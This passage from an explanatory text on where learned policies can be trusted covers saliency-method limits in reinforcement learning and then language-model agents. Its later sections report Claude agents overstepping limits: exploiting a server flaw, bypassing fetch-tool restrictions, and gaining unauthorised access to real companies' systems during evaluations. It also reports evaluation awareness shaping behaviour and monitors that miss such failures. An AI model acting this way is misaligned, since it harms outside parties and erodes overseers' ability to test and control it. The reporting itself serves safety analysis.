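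*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes later work arguing that the results of these tests depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when researchers combined several objects in one image to make the relevant region easier to distinguish, so failing the original test is not conclusive. Passing either version isn't enough to justify the inference about the coin, because a map can depend on the trained weights without predicting what the agent will do in new levels.

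### What an attribution leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credit for all features adds up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, both have these properties.

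The proof works because completeness ties the attribution to the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose two models each take the brightness of a scene as their only input. The brightness is currently 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(0.5) − f(0), where f is the model's output. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.4 at a brightness of 0.5, so brightness gets an attribution of 0.4 in both. But the first model's output rises steadily and continues to rise past 0.5, while the second's rises to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.3 and then falls. Turning up the lights therefore raises the first output and lowers the second.

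Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two kinds of behaviour near an input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a pair like this. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide between the two must therefore satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the lowest chance of recognising the second behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity is the same for the first. Random guessing does equally well. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

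This is a worst-case result, and attribution might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image test treated each pixel as a feature, so it is less informative about whole objects such as coins.

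The simplest alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. For a model whose output can't change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether changing ten features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula for a single feature is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

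where ε is the change in output, δ the change in the feature, L the model's maximum rate of change and n the number of runs. With the same figures, five runs are enough. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features, so direct testing is cheap for a question about one coin and hopeless for every combination of pixels.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and suggests crediting groups instead of single features. Group credit would suit the coin and the wall in one respect, since the pair predicts reward. But a developer who learns that the group matters still has to find out whether the agent will follow the coin or the wall when the two are separated.

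### What people conclude from explanations

Even an imperfect explanation might be useful if it made people suspicious of the right models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on a spurious cue, a feature with no real connection to the breed. The researchers warned only half the participants about possible spurious cues.

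Participants received one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. The first, SmoothGrad, averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image. The second, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on concepts the user defined in advance. The third used influence functions to rank training images. These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
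|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to clearly reject the defective model, and only when they were given a warning. The explanations may still have helped a little, because the median rating of the defective model fell from 4 to 3 even without a warning. That drop would be useful to a developer who treats a rating of 3 as a reason for more tests. But influence functions lowered the rating of the sound model just as much.

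The maps also gave false positives. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues added a visible tag to pictures of dogs and measured how closely gradient maps matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not, so the maps highlighted the tag in both cases. A blurred background was hard to detect with any of the methods, even for someone who knew to look for it.

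*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. But it evaluates the explanations themselves, and people can fail to extract the useful information they contain.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman. One was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a frame from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

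People were right 22.5% of the time with saliency maps from SARFA, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. They were right 53.0% of the time with short videos of what the agent had done from a similar position in training. People were generally overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how well they thought they understood an explanation.

SARFA's maps had helped chess players solve puzzles, so the method can be useful. But it explains the next move, and the same move can serve several goals. An agent that turns left may be going for a dot or escaping from a ghost. The participants were members of the public who typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey, so specialists who saw more frames might do better. Still, the comparison with videos suggests that a developer who wants to identify an agent's goal should start by watching what it does.

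Other kinds of explanation have also had trouble. *ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts car crashes by a simulated driving agent, and changes to the agent's earlier actions that would have avoided them. These explanations did not make people better at diagnosing or correcting the failures.

### The diversity hypothesis

How easy a network is to interpret may depend on its training distribution. The researchers who analysed the original CoinRun agent proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that people can usually make sense of a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found interpretable features for objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and features at that lower level seemed to be mostly memorised combinations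 of colours.

To test the idea, two agents were trained on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers, who were not told the number of levels, then judged whether each agent's features consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table shows averages over agents and judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
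|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed over 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not distinguish them. When an agent was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of a level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Agents trained on few levels were the least reliable on new levels and the hardest to interpret.

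The ratings are noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other called 8.75% interpretable. The judges could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on from the smoothness of its value estimate, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven.

If diverse training is what makes features readable, developers will find attribution easiest to read for policies that already generalise better, and hardest to read for the ones most likely to fail. Readable features also don't guarantee that a policy has learned the right goal. The published agent had a clear coin feature and completed nearly all ordinary levels. But the generator had varied almost everything except the coin's position relative to the end wall, which mattered when the coin was moved.

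### Using attribution to propose tests

The best defence of attribution is that it suggests hypotheses for experiments to test. Atrey and colleagues recommend this use and suggest stating each claim in a form that an experiment could refute, naming the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. For CoinRun, the claim might be that the coin is salient because the agent has learned to locate coins and will therefore go to a coin anywhere in a level. Moving the coin refutes this claim. Atrey and colleagues also found a paper claiming that an agent "misunderstood" an object, which is much harder to test because it doesn't predict any particular behaviour.

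More systematic measurements could improve the hypotheses. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency to study how an agent's attention develops, instead of interpreting a few striking frames. It cites earlier work in which Atari agents' attention gradually became more like human gaze as they improved. Such a trend could help a developer notice an unusual training run. But it is still a correlation, and an agent that looks at the coin may still run past it.

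*ReCCoVER* (2022) automates the experiments. It sets features of the environment to new values to break their usual correlations, and trains separate policies that each use only some of the features. If a policy that ignores a feature does better in the altered environment, the original policy had probably wrongly relied on that feature. Checking every subset of ten features would require training 1,024 policies. Attribution could shorten the list of subsets to check, which may be where it saves the most work.

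Shortening the list is risky when two cues are redundant, as under V₃, because a perturbation map may highlight neither. So a developer should also list the things that always occur together in the training data and test the policy where they occur separately, whatever the maps highlight. For CoinRun, a developer can write that list without access to the network, because the game's rules place every coin at the end of the level.

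## Language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out written instructions by using software tools to do things such as edit files, run commands, fetch web pages or send emails. It is a learned policy, like the robot arm's. Its observation is the text it has received so far, including the results of earlier tool use, and its action is its next message or command. A rollout is one attempt at a task. The competence envelope is defined the same way, but describing which tasks lie inside it is much harder.

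### Permissions as an operating domain

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) mostly lists features of its surroundings. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a list of permitted tasks, tools, accounts and data. Here is one for an imaginary agent that answers emails for the shop with the returned goods.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | How a program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions about returns, and refunds for damaged goods | It has to interpret the email |
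| Tools | Order database, refund system, email | Compare each command with a list |
| Account | The agent's own, with no access to prices or staff records | The database refuses other requests |
| Data | Orders placed by the customer who wrote | Match the email address to the order |
| Amount | Up to £50 per refund | Compare two numbers |

The last four rows are easier to enforce than most road conditions. A program between the agent and the refund system can reject a £60 refund whatever the model outputs, while no one can stop rain from falling on the shuttle. Enforcing these rows doesn't make the agent competent, however, and it can still refund £40 to a customer whose mug arrived intact.

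Developers already declare limits of this kind. In its system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI describes Codex agents as "intended to operate within isolated, secure environments". These environments, called sandboxes, restrict what a program can reach on a computer or network. The type of sandbox varies by product, so one model can have several operating domains.

OpenAI also uses the intended domain to justify accepting a weakness. On a test with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, 6.7% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it did not expect anyone to use the model in conversational products. The shuttle's developer makes the same argument when leaving night driving out of the safety case. Although OpenAI can keep the model out of a chat product,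 users of the coding product can still type any request.

A rule for a single tool is easier to assess. Willison (2025), a software developer, examined the restrictions on a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models fetch web pages. The tool accepts addresses from the user's messages and from some earlier tool results, but not addresses that the model made up. This rule is readable and has an objective boundary, as ISO 34503 requires of an ODD, and a program can enforce it without interpreting anything. Willison thinks it gives good protection against common attempts to trick an agent into leaking private data.

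The rule is weaker than it looks because many applications insert text from strangers into the user's message, so an address there may not be one the user chose. A developer can respond by restricting the agent to a list of approved websites, such as the parcel company's tracking site. But even a perfect list doesn't control what the agent does on those sites. A government website may have both opening hours and a form with legal consequences, so the specification also needs to distinguish reading a page from submitting a form.

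### Why text resists a short list

The "tasks" row is the hard one. A customer might write, "The mug arrived cracked, so please refund it, unless my husband has already asked, in which case send a new one to his office." This email combines a refund, a condition, a replacement and a change of address. The shop's table permits the refund but doesn't cover the rest.

A few physical parameters, such as the block's position and friction, largely determine the robot arm's correct movement. No comparable list determines the correct reply to an email, and adding the word "not" to the email can reverse what the agent should do. The number of possible inputs does not explain this difference between the two tasks. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, most of them nonsense, and there are far more possible camera images.

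Broad categories of request are a poor way to define where a language-model agent can be trusted. Under the ISO convention, "questions about returns" would include questions in every language, legal threats and questions about a neighbour's order. An out-of-distribution detector also helps little, because a model trained on a large share of the internet has probably processed similar sentences before. Developers therefore tend to restrict what the agent can do rather than what people can ask.

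### Agents outside their intended scope

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude agents that went beyond what the company intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or fee, and got around limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified them and describes the impact as minimal.

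Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this limit is simple to enforce, but it makes the tests less like deployment, where many agents use the live web.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Each exercise asked the model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The declared domain was therefore wrong about the network and incomplete about the targets.

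A clearer specification would probably have helped one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Clearer evidence hardly changed its actions until the evidence became unambiguous. Yet separate copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The model could recognise that it had left its domain, but in the middle of the task it mostly explained the signs away, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

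A monitor that relies on a model's own output can repeat the model's mistakes. One that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, much as an ODD monitor that reuses a car's perception model misses any cones the car misses. Anthropic found that its newer live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

The rate of these failures depends almost entirely on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, spread over seven runs, at that level of severity. That is about one run in 69 million, but very few of those runs can have offered the same opportunity. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The figure was about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

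Anthropic's tests before release had missed this failure because they never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

### Human difficulty as a guide to the boundary

If nobody can list the requests an agent can handle, a developer might instead describe where it can be trusted by task difficulty, measured for instance by how long a task takes a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents perform the company's own research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents succeeded without human help.

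| Tasks | Period in 2026 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

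In October, success was 11 percentage points lower in the longer time band, while the gap between the two kinds of work was 54 points. Knowing how long a task takes a human helps somewhat in predicting success, but a developer who used only that would put many tasks on the wrong side of the boundary. Task length could still explain part of the 54-point gap if the monitoring tasks were mostly short. A fairer comparison would take both kinds of work from the same time band.

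OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could contribute to the rise since March. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, increasing monitoring from a tenth of these tasks to half would raise overall success from about 30% to 52%, even though the agents were no better at either.

At these rates, none of the kinds of task would fall inside the envelope at ε = 0.2, though monitoring comes close. The agents can still be worth using, because a person can check the code and discard failed attempts. As with the race car and its safety filter, an agent and its reviewer together have a wider envelope than the agent alone.

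Outside evaluators have found the same unevenness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. But it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions, which a person able to solve those tasks would rarely do, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

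METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with these tasks and would have needed harder ones. When it evaluated the later Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. The title of a broader update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Automatic scoring gives the poorest coverage of the part of the boundary that matters most for open-ended work.

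### When an agent suspects a test

A language model may detect that a test scenario looks artificial and behave differently than it would in deployment. This problem doesn't arise with a robot arm, which cannot distinguish a test block from a customer's block.

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was connected to its behaviour. According to the system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

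Suppose a developer sees no failures in 299 tests, normally enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. If the agent's suspicion that it was being tested shaped its behaviour in 43% of them, only about 170 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.7%. If the share were 95%, only 15 tests would count and the bound would be 18%. Even these bounds are optimistic, because the tests that arouse no suspicion may be the mildest.

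The calculation treats the other tests as worthless, but they could make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. An agent that suspects a test might behave more carefully, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would take such actions against a real company, although Mythos 5 had stated the same thing when its target was real.

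cheema's main criticism is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2. The criticism is fair, because the 43% figure counts choices that awareness shaped, not choices that it made safer. A developer could estimate the effect by running the same task in versions that look more and less realistic. Anthropic did something similar when it edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes, so measuring it in more transcripts would not be enough.

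### Agents' predictions of their own success

An agent that could predict its own failures could decline those tasks, and the developer would need to do less to map in advance where it can be trusted. The evidence from Mythos 5.2 is indirect but not encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. Yet its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes it as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

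That judgement comes from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems. The model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. It was still very useful, and in each of two scenarios at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Overrating an idea is different from overrating one's chance of completing a task, but an agent can't reliably judge whether its research has succeeded if it can't tell whether the result is new.

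A direct test would ask the agent for a probability of success before each task and compare the answers with the results. Good calibration alone would not be enough. An agent's predictions are worth using only if they beat a table of past success rates for each type of task. For example, if an agent succeeds on 79% of 50 monitoring tasks and 25% of 50 serving tasks, predicting 52% for every task is perfectly calibrated on average but gives no reason to decline any of them. A table of the two success rates has a higher AUROC, at 0.77. If the agent uses the table to decline all the serving tasks, its success rate on the remaining tasks is 79% instead of 52%, but it gives up about 12 tasks it would have completed.

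An agent must also be able to decline after it has started a task. In one of the four cybersecurity incidents, an internal Anthropic model eventually identified its target as real and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, so this fallback was unreliable. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That agent needed a way to stop and report that it could not finish, which a developer can provide without knowing where the boundary lies.
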